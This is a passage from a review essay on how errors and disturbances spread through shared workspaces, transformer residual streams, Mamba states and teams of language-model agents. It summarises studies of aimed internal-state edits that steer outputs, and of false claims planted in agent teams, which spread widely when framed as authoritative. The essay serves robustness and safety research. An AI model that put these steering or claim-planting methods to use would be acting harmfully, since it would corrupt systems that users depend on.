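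A workspace can also help when an input disappears. Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025), in *Multimodal Dreaming*, trained agents on images and lists of attributes, then removed one of the two. Agents with a workspace performed almost as well as before, while those without one failed completely. However, the researchers set the workspace to use only the remaining input. An agent that has to detect which input has failed may do worse.

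### An experiment that would isolate sharing

A better test would use several networks and vary only whether they all receive the same noise. Suppose five networks answer the same question, each reading its own copy of one workspace's contents. The experimenter adds noise to the copies just before the networks read them. In one condition, all five copies get the same noise. In the other, each copy gets its own noise of the same strength. The trained networks are identical in both conditions, so any difference in the system's accuracy must come from whether the noise is shared.

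Which condition is worse would depend on how the system combines the answers. Suppose the noise leaves each reader right 75 percent of the time, and common noise makes all five wrong on the same occasions. The system's accuracy would be:

| | Common noise | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| The majority decides | 75% | about 90% |
| All five must be right | 75% | about 24% |

An error shared by all the readers is therefore worse than independent errors when the readers vote, but better when a single wrong answer ruins the result. The experimenter could also vary reach separately, by adding noise to anywhere from one to all five copies.

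*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (Shang, 2026) describes a system that would suit such a test. It broadcasts a shared text to several language-model agents, including one that proposes ideas, one that criticises them and one that picks a winner. An experimenter could put a false statement in the shared text, or put the same statement in only one agent's copy.

Readers trained on a shared workspace might learn to be more sensitive to noise than readers trained on private memories, but adding noise at the moment of reading can't test this. A test would require training both kinds of system in the same way, each with and without the penalty for wrong predictions about its own reports. Phua's main results cover only the shared-workspace system, with and without the penalty.

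The systems should also be the same size. Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Communication in modular robotic motor control*, trained two modules to control a pair of simulated arms. Removing the connections between the modules also removes weights, which makes the network smaller, so in one control they replaced each connection with an equally large one linking a module to its own earlier state.

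In the main experiment, the modules succeeded 87.6 percent of the time without communication, 88.8 percent with delayed communication and 77.5 percent with instant communication. Li and colleagues suggest that a delay may stop each module from depending too much on the other's current state. The noise was in the commands to the muscles rather than in the messages, so the experiment doesn't measure how the modules respond to a corrupted message. But the results suggest that a comparison between shared and private memory should keep the timing the same.

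*Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026) describes a variant that replaces a shared channel with direct attention between modules. This also changes how modules select which messages to read, so either change could explain a difference in performance.

Some language models develop a workspace-like structure during training, like the one that Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare with the human brain. Researchers have no otherwise identical model without that structure to use as a control, but they can still disturb such a model's internal state and measure how the later layers respond.

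## Perturbations in the residual stream of a language model

Every layer of a transformer can read what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so a disturbance there can affect every later layer. Researchers can measure this effect by changing the stream partway through a model and comparing the result with an undisturbed run. These experiments suggest that later layers often absorb a small random disturbance, but that a disturbance of the same size in a well-chosen direction can change the model's answer.

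### How a disturbance passes through the layers

Suppose the stream at one token holds the vector x. The next layer computes f(x) and adds it, so the stream becomes x + f(x). If a small disturbance δ enters before this layer, the layer's output changes by about Jδ, where J is the layer's Jacobian. The disturbance is then δ + Jδ, or (I + J)δ, where I is the identity matrix. After L layers it is

(I + J_L) ⋯ (I + J₂)(I + J₁)δ.

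For two layers, this multiplies out to δ + J₁δ + J₂δ + J₂J₁δ. The first term, δ, is the original disturbance, still in the stream. J₁δ and J₂δ are the two layers' direct responses to it, and J₂J₁δ is the second layer's response to the change in the first layer's output.

A disturbance stays in the residual stream unless some layer cancels it by adding its opposite. If each of 30 layers cancels a tenth of what it receives, about 4 percent of the disturbance remains. If each layer instead adds a tenth, the disturbance grows 17-fold. Attention heads, which copy information between tokens, can also carry the disturbance to later tokens.

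Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, rescaling the vector to a standard length. The stream usually gets longer as layers add to it, so a disturbance of fixed size becomes a smaller share of what later layers read, even if no layer cancels any of it. For example, a disturbance of length 1 is 10 percent of a stream of length 10, but only 2 percent once the stream's length reaches 50. A fair comparison between layers therefore has to scale the disturbance to the length of the stream at each layer. Normalisation also undoes any disturbance that only stretches or shrinks the whole vector.

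### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same phrase with "in" as the last word, and recorded each model's residual stream at the last word after the first layer. They then ran the model on mixtures of the two states, going gradually from all of one to all of the other, and measured how far its final state moved.

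In untrained models, the final state moved almost in proportion to the mixture, but in trained models it hardly moved except for a jump near the middle. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts on either side of the jump stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, they found that the jump became steeper with more training and in larger models. They saw similar results in four other model families, but not in Gemma.

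The more robust the final state is near the two prompts, the more sensitive it must be between them, because it still has to get all the way from one prompt's result to the other's. If it stayed still for the first and last 40 percent of the way, it would change five times as fast as a proportional response over the remaining 20 percent. Training seems to lower sensitivity around ordinary states and raise it at the boundaries between them. If so, a small disturbance is harmless unless the state is already close to a boundary, and a test that averages over many prompts could miss the few whose states are close to one.

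In one model, the jump was smoother when the researchers made the change after the seventh layer instead of the first, perhaps because fewer layers remained to absorb the change.

### Disturbances that fade and disturbances that build up

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added the pattern for a concept, such as "Origami", to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B while the model read a sentence. The part of the disturbance that lay along the added direction shrank exponentially over the following layers. This resembles self-repair, in which later layers make up for a fault in an earlier one, but the same shrinkage would occur if later layers turned the disturbance into a different pattern instead of cancelling it.

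At least some of the injected pattern probably turned into something else as it faded, because information about it still reached the model's answers. The researchers told the model that one of ten sentences contained an injected thought and asked it which one. It chose correctly in up to 88 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent by chance, but it could only guess when the injection came after about the eighth of its 32 layers.

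A strong injection at the first layer also had a cruder effect. When the researchers asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought, the injection raised its score for "yes" relative to "no" by about 3.2. It did the same for questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. On the detection question, "no" had started about 4 points ahead, so on average it stayed ahead even though the injection shifted the scores.

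In some models, disturbances build up across layers. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, corrupted text with typos, scanning errors and similar-sounding words, then compared the residual stream at each layer with the stream for the clean text. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, a fifth to three fifths of the initial difference had disappeared by the final layer. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, almost none of it had disappeared for most kinds of corruption, and the difference grew with depth. This growth was stronger in larger models. In Qwen2.5, the average difference in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the shallowest third at 1.5 billion parameters, and 4.1 times at 14 billion.

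These are input perturbations, so the same models might still dampen noise added directly to the stream. A typo can produce a different but plausible word, and later layers may process that word's meaning instead of cancelling the change. A larger change in the stream also didn't mean more mistakes. Three further kinds of typo changed Llama-3-8B's final states about five times as much as Phi-3.5's. But Llama-3-8B still correctly answered 87 to 90 percent of the questions it had got right on clean text, compared with 60 to 72 percent for Phi-3.5.

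### A test for error correction

Layers must distinguish noise from content to remove only the noise. One theory of how they do this starts from superposition, the idea that models store more concepts than the stream has dimensions. The directions for these concepts can't all be at right angles, so each active concept adds a little false signal to others. To compute reliably, layers would have to suppress these false signals and still respond to real ones. They should therefore respond more to a disturbance along one concept's direction than to an equally large disturbance that mixes several concepts' directions.

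Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six models. They took the stream vector a at an early layer, usually layer 2, and rotated it by an angle α towards a direction d:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d.

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, and d has length 1 and is at right angles to a. The rotation changes the vector's direction but not its length. The researchers measured how far the stream had moved by the second-to-last layer. For small angles the stream barely moved, which they call an activation plateau. They recorded the angle at which the movement passed half the largest movement that the weaker of two directions could cause.

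To find the direction for a concept such as gender, they averaged the differences between the model's states on matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated the stream towards mixtures of two concepts and fitted the results to

(x/x₁)^p + (y/x₂)^p = 1,

where x and y are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just leaves the plateau, and x₁ and x₂ are the amounts needed when each direction acts alone. If p is 2, the boundary of the plateau is an ellipse. After adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each direction, only the total size of the disturbance matters. If p is above 2, a mixture has to be larger than a single concept to have the same effect. As p grows without limit, the boundary becomes a rectangle, and each direction has its own independent threshold.

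In Gemma-2-9B, the exponents were:

| Directions | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from matched sentences | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Concept-like parts found by a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Directions in which the stream varies most | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.02 |

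The mean for concept directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all six models, and also when the researchers varied the layers, the threshold and the way they measured the response. It fell steadily towards 2 as they turned the directions away from the concepts.

An exponent above 2 allows a plateau to have more separate narrow directions than the space has dimensions. An exponent of 2 gives an ellipse, which has only as many axes as the space has dimensions. On a flat page, for example, an ellipse can be narrow in one direction, but it can't have three separate narrow directions with bulges between them. A model that stores more concepts than it has dimensions would need a plateau with many such directions, one for each concept to which it is especially sensitive.

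The measured effect is small, though. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two concepts has to be only about 5 percent larger than either concept alone to have the same effect. If the formula also held for 1,000 equally sensitive concepts at right angles, a disturbance spread evenly over all of them would have to be about 1.6 times as large as one along a single concept. That would help against random noise, but it probably isn't enough to explain the plateaus.

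The true exponent p may be higher, because the concept directions are only estimates. In a small artificial network where the researchers knew the true directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they used moderately wrong directions. If p were 3 to 3.4, the evenly spread disturbance would have to be three to four times as large.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the plateaus may not come from error correction. Training might make models more generally robust, or later layers might pull any unusual state back towards the ordinary range. The models would still treat concept directions differently from random ones, but for another reason.

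Correction that protects concepts wouldn't stop an error such as writing the pattern for Lyon instead of the one for Paris, because Lyon is also an ordinary concept.

### Whether the widely shared part is the sensitive part

If many components read the same pattern and respond to it, a disturbance along that pattern should do more damage than one elsewhere. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides a way to look for such patterns, called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, Anthropic's researchers computed how a small change in the stream affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

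J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ. For a single token, the quantity inside the average is the product of (I + J) terms given earlier. Combining J_ℓ with the model's table for turning final states into word scores gives one direction for each word in its vocabulary. Pushing the stream along a word's direction tends to make the model more likely to produce that word, now or later.

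The J-space is the set of states that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can form. It contains the patterns for "spider" and "France" that the researchers swapped in earlier examples.

The researchers chose these directions for their average effect on the model's words, so that effect is unsurprising. Their effect on other components is more informative. In the layers from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model, the next MLP block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, amplifies them up to about ten times as much as random directions. The directions that individual neurons write to are amplified about as much as random ones. The researchers measured this by feeding each direction to the block by itself, so the amplification may differ in a normal context.

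About 1 percent of the attention heads in those layers copy J-space patterns from token to token. When the researchers switched these heads off, a third of the 25 strongest words disappeared from the J-space in the worst-affected layers, compared with 14 percent when they switched off random heads. The model's success rate at naming a concept the researchers had injected fell from 54 to 9 percent. But its most likely next word changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads.

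Suppressing the J-space itself also had uneven effects. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at every token, apart from those for words the model was about to say. The model lost nearly all its multi-step reasoning and did much worse than a smaller model at translation, summarising and sonnet writing. Its performance barely changed on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. The widely shared part of the stream seems unusually sensitive, but much of what the model does hardly depends on it.

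The J-space may also filter out weak disturbances. Anthropic's researchers blended the input patterns for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the residual stream changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, where the workspace begins, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the blend changed. A disturbance too weak to cause the switch would mostly disappear there, while a slightly stronger one could replace one concept with another.

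### Differences from a workspace in the brain

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the J-space with the brain's workspace and find several differences, some relevant to fragility. In their theory, a strong enough stimulus sets off a sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity called ignition, while the activity from a weaker one dies away. They accept that the country experiment points towards ignition in the model, but do not consider ignition fully demonstrated yet.

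They also note that 25 active patterns is far more than the limit of around three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. But many of the patterns overlap in meaning. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six stayed in the J-space at a time.

According to Dehaene and Naccache, the brain's workspace should have dedicated neurons, whereas J-space patterns in a language model use the same units that carry everything else. A fault in one unit could disturb both the workspace and other processing. Separate directions may limit interference between the two, but they don't protect the workspace from a fault in the hardware or the stored numbers.

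A transformer also lacks the recurrent loops that keep a pattern active in the brain. This limits both how far an error can grow within one pass and the chances to correct it.

Mamba models do have an internal loop, because each layer keeps a recurrent state that it updates at every token and carries forward. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the Jacobian lens to this state and found workspace-like content there too. On a question about the Space Needle, the concept "Seattle" stayed at the top of one layer's recurrent state until the end of the prompt, while in the residual stream it dropped out of the top 100 for part of the question and then returned. An error might likewise disappear from the stream, survive in the recurrent state and affect a later token.

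A second store doesn't necessarily protect against tampering. In Mamba-2, edits to the recurrent state alone put a chosen word among the model's five most likely answers in 77 percent of trials. Making the model use the new concept was harder. In Mamba-3, state edits produced the correct revised answer to a two-step question in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the stream and the state together never did. Edited models often named the new concept instead of answering the question about it.

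### Layers that change most and layers that matter most

The layer where a disturbance looks largest may be a poor place to repair it. In the experiment with corrupted text, Labiosa and colleagues also replaced the stream at one layer with its state from the clean text and counted how many lost answers this recovered. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3, the replacement tended to recover more answers at layers where the clean and corrupted streams differed less, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.88.

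In Llama-3, the explanation may be that the difference builds up with depth and is largest well after the early layers, where a repair could have prevented it. This doesn't explain Phi-3.5, where the difference starts large and then shrinks. The correlations are also less certain than they look. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so each correlation rests on the equivalent of only about three to five independent layers. In the other three models, even restoring the clean state at every layer recovered at most about two thirds of the lost answers, so the method wasn't reliable enough for those results to count.

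The researchers then trained small add-on modules to repair the damage. Modules in early layers did the most harm because they changed the input to every later layer, even when the text was clean. In Qwen2.5-7B, the worst placement lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 7.8 percentage points. Repairing a shared channel can therefore also disturb the layers that depend on it.

The direction of a disturbance can also determine when its effect appears. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda started from the direction for the word each model was about to produce and divided the rest of the stream according to how much it varied between prompts. Disrupting the most variable directions changed the output immediately and often made the model treat the prompt as a different task. Disrupting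 the next most variable group changed the output only several words later and did not make the model switch tasks. A test that checks only the next word would therefore miss some disturbances that the stream has not absorbed.

### Single weights and dimensions

Some models depend heavily on a few weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a few "super weights" to zero, which are weights that produce extremely large values inside the model. Zeroing them raised OLMo-7B's perplexity on ordinary text from 9.6 to about 42,000. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so this was almost as bad as guessing at random from the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell much less, from 73 to 61 percent, because choosing among four given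 answers is far easier than writing text.

The large values matter more than the size of the weights. Subramanian and colleagues found that the same few positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples they tested. Five models collapsed when the researchers removed weights that earlier work had identified by tracing such spikes. In five other models, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect.

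A language model can depend heavily on a single dimension of its residual stream. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) set one dimension at a time to zero in every layer and tested the models on 57 subjects. Removing the dimension whose loss did the most harm in each subject lowered Qwen-3-8B's average accuracy from 73 to 22 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Removing the hundredth most harmful to lose lowered it by only 1.3 percentage points.

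In Gemma-2-2B, perturbing the worst dimension lowered the score by 15 points. Some of that drop could be luck, because the researchers picked the worst of many dimensions using only 50 questions per subject. Qwen's 51-point drop is too large for luck to explain. The pattern resembles that of a network that depends on a few hubs.

These collapses don't necessarily mean that a system is fragile to small disturbances, because removing a single coordinate can be a large disturbance. Wang and Reid found that one coordinate in Mamba-2 accounts for 85 percent of the stream's squared length. Removing it changes the stream by about 92 percent of its length, and the model lost all 37 of its correct answers. In Mamba-3, where one coordinate accounts for 94 percent, the model lost all 32. In Mamba-1 and the hybrid model Nemotron, the largest coordinate accounts for only about 20 percent, and the models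 kept most of their correct answers when it was removed.

Normalisation may explain part of this contrast. Removing the dominant coordinate from Mamba-2's stream leaves it at about 39 percent of its original length. Rescaling it to the standard length then makes all the other coordinates about 2.6 times too large. In Mamba-1 and Nemotron, the same removal and rescaling makes them only about 12 percent too large. Since every layer reads the rescaled stream, losing one coordinate can distort the whole input to every layer.

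Super weights are a stronger example of fragility, because they are a tiny fraction of a model's billions of parameters, and an attacker or a hardware fault that changed one could do a lot of damage.

Global sharing might cause these dependencies if it gives a single stream too many jobs. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests this idea by giving small language models a separate, protected channel for their answers. The extreme values formed again inside that channel, and pressure to keep most of its numbers near zero made them stronger. They seem to form wherever the model reads out its answer, even in a channel that doesn't have to do every job.

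### Random noise and aimed changes

In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama-3.1-8B's, random noise typically has to be about 64 times (√4,096) as large as a targeted change to move the activations equally far in a particular direction. Stable regions, and any correction that favours concepts over mixtures, increase the difference further.

Wang and Reid compared aimed edits of the recurrent state with random edits of the same size. An edit succeeded if it put a chosen word, such as "Brazil" in place of "Canada", among the model's five most likely next words:

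| Model | Aimed edits | Random edits of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 65% | 0% |
| Mamba-2 | 77% | 0% |
| Mamba-3 | 91% | at most 1.4% |
| Nemotron | 79% | at most 2.7% |

This comparison shows that the size of the edits can't explain why the aimed edits succeeded. The random edits may still have done harm, because they could have changed the answer to some other word.

Aimed edits can also work when they are very small. In another test on Mamba-2, the researchers limited each edit to about 0.026 percent of the size of the state it changed, but made edits at 33 layers and at every token of the prompt. The chosen word moved up the model's ranking in 332 of 335 trials and reached the top five in 49. Random edits under the same limit never moved it into the top five. By comparison, Phua's small agent failed under random noise of about 4 percent.

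A targeted change still has to match how the model represents the concept. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the model's representations of countries, animals, months and numbers on 192 questions, the model gave the answer that matched the new concept in 76 cases, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. An attacker would therefore need to know which directions the model uses for a task and have access to its internal state.

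Writing out intermediate steps can protect a model from internal disturbances. Suppressing the J-space of Anthropic's model reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, probably because it could reread its intermediate results. But if a disturbance changes a word in that working, the model reads the wrong word as part of its normal input, and the error isn't weakened. The faulty repairs that Labiosa and colleagues tested harmed written mathematics solutions far more than multiple-choice answers, which suggests that such errors build up as the text gets longer.

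## How errors spread among communicating language-model agents

When one agent reads another's message, an error in the message looks like any other text. *From Spark to Fire* reports an experiment on how far a single error can spread between agents. The researchers built teams of three or four agents on six popular software frameworks. They gave the agent that started the work one false claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted an agent as infected if its output repeated or relied on the claim, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it.

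In five of the six frameworks, every agent was infected in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89 percent of agents were infected. The claim spread even in teams that included a reviewer.

Two of the frameworks pass work down a chain, two use a star with a manager in the middle, and two use a mesh, in which all the agents read one shared conversation. The mesh is the closest to global sharing, and the claim reached every agent in the mesh teams within three steps. But those teams had only three agents, so each agent had about one turn in that time. MetaGPT, which uses a chain, also ended with every agent infected. In teams this small, broadcasting could speed up the claim's spread by only a step or two.

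The experiment also made the first agent likely to accept the claim, because the researchers put it in that agent's system-level instructions, which developers train language models to follow. The results therefore show what happens after one agent has accepted an error, but provide little evidence about how easily an agent accepts one.

### A model of adoption

To describe the spread, the researchers let s_i(t) be the chance that agent i holds the claim in round t, and updated it by the rule

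s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − ∏_j (1 − β s_j(t))],

where the product runs over the agents that agent i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it didn't hold the claim and at least one source convinced it. If β is 0.37 and an agent reads four others that all hold the claim, the chance of adopting it in one round is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84 percent.

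While few agents hold the claim, this rule reduces to the linear rule that gives the epidemic threshold, so the claim should spread if β times the network's spectral radius is greater than δ.

The researchers fitted the rule to teams of five agents passing on a meaningless codeword for five rounds, with 20 trials of each arrangement. The spectral radii below follow from the wiring:

| Arrangement | β | δ | Spectral radius | Agents reached |
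|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Complete network | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some two-way links | 0.85 | 0.02 | at most 1.7 | 82% |

β is lowest in the complete network, where each agent has the most sources. It should be similar in all four arrangements if it measured only how easily an agent adopts what it reads. Agents may give each source less weight when they have several, as busy Twitter users seem to do. In that case, a β measured in a small chain would overstate the risk of errors spreading in a dense team.

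The one-way chain contradicts the spreading condition. Its spectral radius is zero, so the condition implies that the codeword should fade, but the codeword reached 92 percent of the agents. The condition covers only growth around loops, and an error can reach every agent once without a loop. If each agent had a single 92 percent chance of copying the codeword from the agent before it, the codeword would already reach 85 percent of the team on average.

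The rule's close fit to the chain is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers started every agent in the model at the same level, the average observed after the first round, instead of placing the codeword at one end. In the model, the first agent reads nobody, so its chance of producing the codeword cannot rise above that level. Even if the other four agents are certain to produce it, the average can reach 92 percent only if the starting level is at least 60 percent. Allowing for a small fitting error, roughly half of the agents or more must have produced the codeword in the first round, so much of the spread happened before the fitted period began.

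The fitted δ is close to zero everywhere, so almost any team with a loop will meet the condition. The condition therefore does little to distinguish safe teams from dangerous ones.

### Errors that start at the centre

In the two star frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, a claim that started with the manager infected 100 percent of the agents. When the claim started with a worker instead, the infection rate was 15.9 percent in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph.

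This gap is much larger than the linear model predicts. In a four-agent star with the same β on every link, a claim that starts at the hub should have about 1.7 times the effect of one that starts at a worker, but the measured ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. The links probably aren't equally strong in both directions, because workers receive the manager's messages as instructions, while the manager receives theirs as reports to assess.

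Both worker rates are also below 25 percent, one agent's share of a team of four. If the rates are average shares of the team, the worker that received the claim often didn't rely on it either. The LangGraph supervisor, which chooses which worker acts next, may sometimes have finished the task without calling that worker.

### How the claim is presented

In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message instead of a system-level instruction, and checked whether the team's final product relied on it. They either stated the claim plainly or presented it as though it carried authority. They ran 60 trials for each framework, presentation and set of tasks. The success rates they report across the three sets of tasks were:

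| Framework | Bare claim | Claim presented with authority |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain (chain) | up to 3% | 85–97% |
| MetaGPT (chain) | up to 47% | 98–100% |
| AutoGen and CAMEL (mesh) | up to 5% | 95–100% |
| LangGraph (star) | up to 12% | 100% |
| CrewAI (star) | up to 3% | 32–52% |

In the mesh teams, every agent could read the false message, whether it was presented as a bare claim or with apparent authority. It almost never got into the final product as a bare claim, but almost always did when it seemed authoritative. The difference therefore came almost entirely from how the agents responded to the message, and sharing everything with everyone did not by itself make the teams fragile.

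The two star frameworks also differed greatly from each other. An authoritative claim succeeded every time in LangGraph but at most about half the time in CrewAI. When the researchers fitted their rule to these trials, β was 0.47 for LangGraph and 0.22 for CrewAI. Details such as how the manager words its requests and merges the answers may therefore matter more than the shape of the network.

Most honest errors probably resemble the bare claim, because they are stated without special emphasis. An honest error from a manager is different, because the manager's position already carries authority.

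### Exposing more agents to the same error

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, varied the number of readers while keeping fixed how those readers responded. They connected six copies of grok-4.3 so that each read two, four or all five of the others. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74 and 90 percent. One agent then sent a false answer with a stated reliability of 80 percent.

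In every network, an average of a third of the direct readers adopted the false answer, so the number rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. The model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, so the only agents that switched were the two whose own sources were less than 80 percent reliable.

In the 12 tasks that Niu and colleagues ran to the end, the error reached 20 percent of the other agents in the ring and 33 percent in both denser networks. Once all the agents with weak sources had seen the error, adding links could expose more agents to it but did no further harm. As the paper acknowledges, the experiment tests whether a model follows a simple rule, so it doesn't establish how often agents believe errors in practice.

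Removing links also has a drawback, because agents use them to compare evidence. Niu and colleagues calculate how the number of links affects both voting accuracy and the spread of errors in a network of 32 agents whose private answers are each right 65 percent of the time. Each agent needs at least 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90 percent of the time. Suppose an agent that holds an error exposes each neighbour to it 0.12 times on average before dropping it. If a third of exposures lead to adoption, errors die out as long as each agent has fewer than 25 neighbours, so any number from 16 to 24 meets both requirements. If two thirds of exposures lead to adoption, errors die out only when each agent has 12 neighbours or fewer, so no number meets both. The calculation assumes that the private answers are independent, which would often be false for copies of one language model.

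### One agent exposed, or all of them

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has the comparison closest to a direct test of sharing. Yu, Lu and colleagues gave the same error either to one agent or to every agent that read the shared task input. They tested three Qwen models in six team arrangements, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Accuracy fell by an average of about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did.

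A widely shared error clearly did more harm here. But in the shared condition, more agents received an error and they all received the same one. Giving every agent a different error would separate these two effects. The error also entered through the task input, so for the team as a whole it was an input perturbation rather than an internal one.

Even when every agent saw the error, the loss in accuracy depended on how the agents were arranged. With the same 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent in the mesh, but only from 34 to 28 percent in a team that revised its work through feedback.

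Yu, Lu and colleagues also provide a way to calculate the one-pass spread that the spectral condition misses. They treat every call to an agent as a separate step, so a team that talks for a fixed number of rounds unfolds into a network without loops. A matrix W holds the strength with which a change in one step's output alters the output of each later step that reads it. The total effect is

I + W + W² + … + W^L,

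where L is the number of links in the longest route. The sum can be large even though W's spectral radius is zero. In a chain of five agents where each passes on 90 percent of a change, the last agent still receives 66 percent of it.

To test this, the researchers ran each question with and without an error, and had another language model score how much each agent's input and output changed. They estimated each agent's response separately, then combined the estimates to predict how much the final answer would change on new questions. The predicted and measured sensitivities of different set-ups had an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that went directly from the injected error to the final answer. The predicted sizes were only slightly more accurate than the regression's, with an average error of 0.23 instead of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method is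 therefore more useful for finding the most sensitive set-up than for predicting how badly it will fail.

### Errors that fade along a chain

Agents can also correct what they read. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracked errors that models made on their own. In 500 runs on ten topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire, two or three agents answered in turn, each reading all the earlier answers. The researchers split each answer into individual claims and used reference facts and a language-model judge to score the claims from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (unsupported).

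The average score for unsupported material fell from 0.42 in the first agent's answer to 0.27 in the third's, a drop of about 36 percent. In chains of two agents, the drop was 16 percent. From one agent to the next, 55 percent of the tracked claims were corrected or became less doubtful, and 7 percent became worse.

However, much of this improvement may come from the order of the models. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for all first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the average for all third agents, so the main runs seem to have put GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third every time. If LLaMA simply makes fewer unsupported claims, the score would fall along the chain even if no agent corrected another.

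A smaller test with other orders suggests that some of the improvement is real. GPT-5.3's score improved from 0.42 when it went first to about 0.33 when it went last. But when it went last, it was reading drafts from models that tend to score better, so part of the improvement could come from copying.

The later agents also lost some correct material. Factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 78.9 to 76.9 percent, and the agents deleted or wrongly "corrected" about 15 percent of claims. An agent can lower its score by replacing a specific statement with a vague one, which is safer but less useful.

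Errors faded in these chains, unlike the planted claims in *From Spark to Fire*, probably because the agents could check the errors against what they already knew. Language models have learned a lot about DNA, but they can't know from training whether a particular company has moved its data.

Repeated discussion may also affect errors differently from a single pass. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* describes six agents that read one another's answers over five rounds. Their unsupported claims had an amplification factor of 1.34, where a value above 1 means growth. The factor was highest, at 1.45, in networks with a few highly connected agents. Feedback could explain the growth, but so could the questions. Some came from a test built around common misconceptions, and agents that share a misconception will tend to confirm it.

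### Differences between models

Newer models still accept many false claims from their teammates, although some resist much better than others. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, on 540 invented claims. In each group, one agent promoted a claim and five others judged it for themselves. The agents exchanged messages for ten rounds and searched a simulated web, where the promoter and any agent it had convinced published supporting articles.

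Asked about the claims alone, the models accepted at most 9 percent of them. After ten rounds, the share of the five agents that accepted a claim was, on average:

| Model | Complete network | Tree | Two linked groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.3% | 50.5% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 38.9% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

In the complete network, the choice of model changed the results by up to 62 percentage points. Wiring usually changed them by only a few points, with Claude Opus 5 as the main exception. But the experiment can't show how much wiring matters, because the three arrangements only limited which agents could message each other, and every agent could still find the false articles by searching the same web.

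Accepting an invented claim was sometimes reasonable. The claims concerned things that don't exist, so the only pages that mentioned them supported them, and a new product with several articles about it may well be real. But this doesn't justify accepting the claims that the researchers classed as impossible, which the Qwen models still did 82 percent of the time.

The agents also tended to make the same errors. With GPT-5.5 in the complete network, all five agents accepted the same 47.5 percent of the claims, which accounts for most of the 52.3 percent average. A majority vote would therefore have removed few of the errors.

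### Correcting and filtering claims

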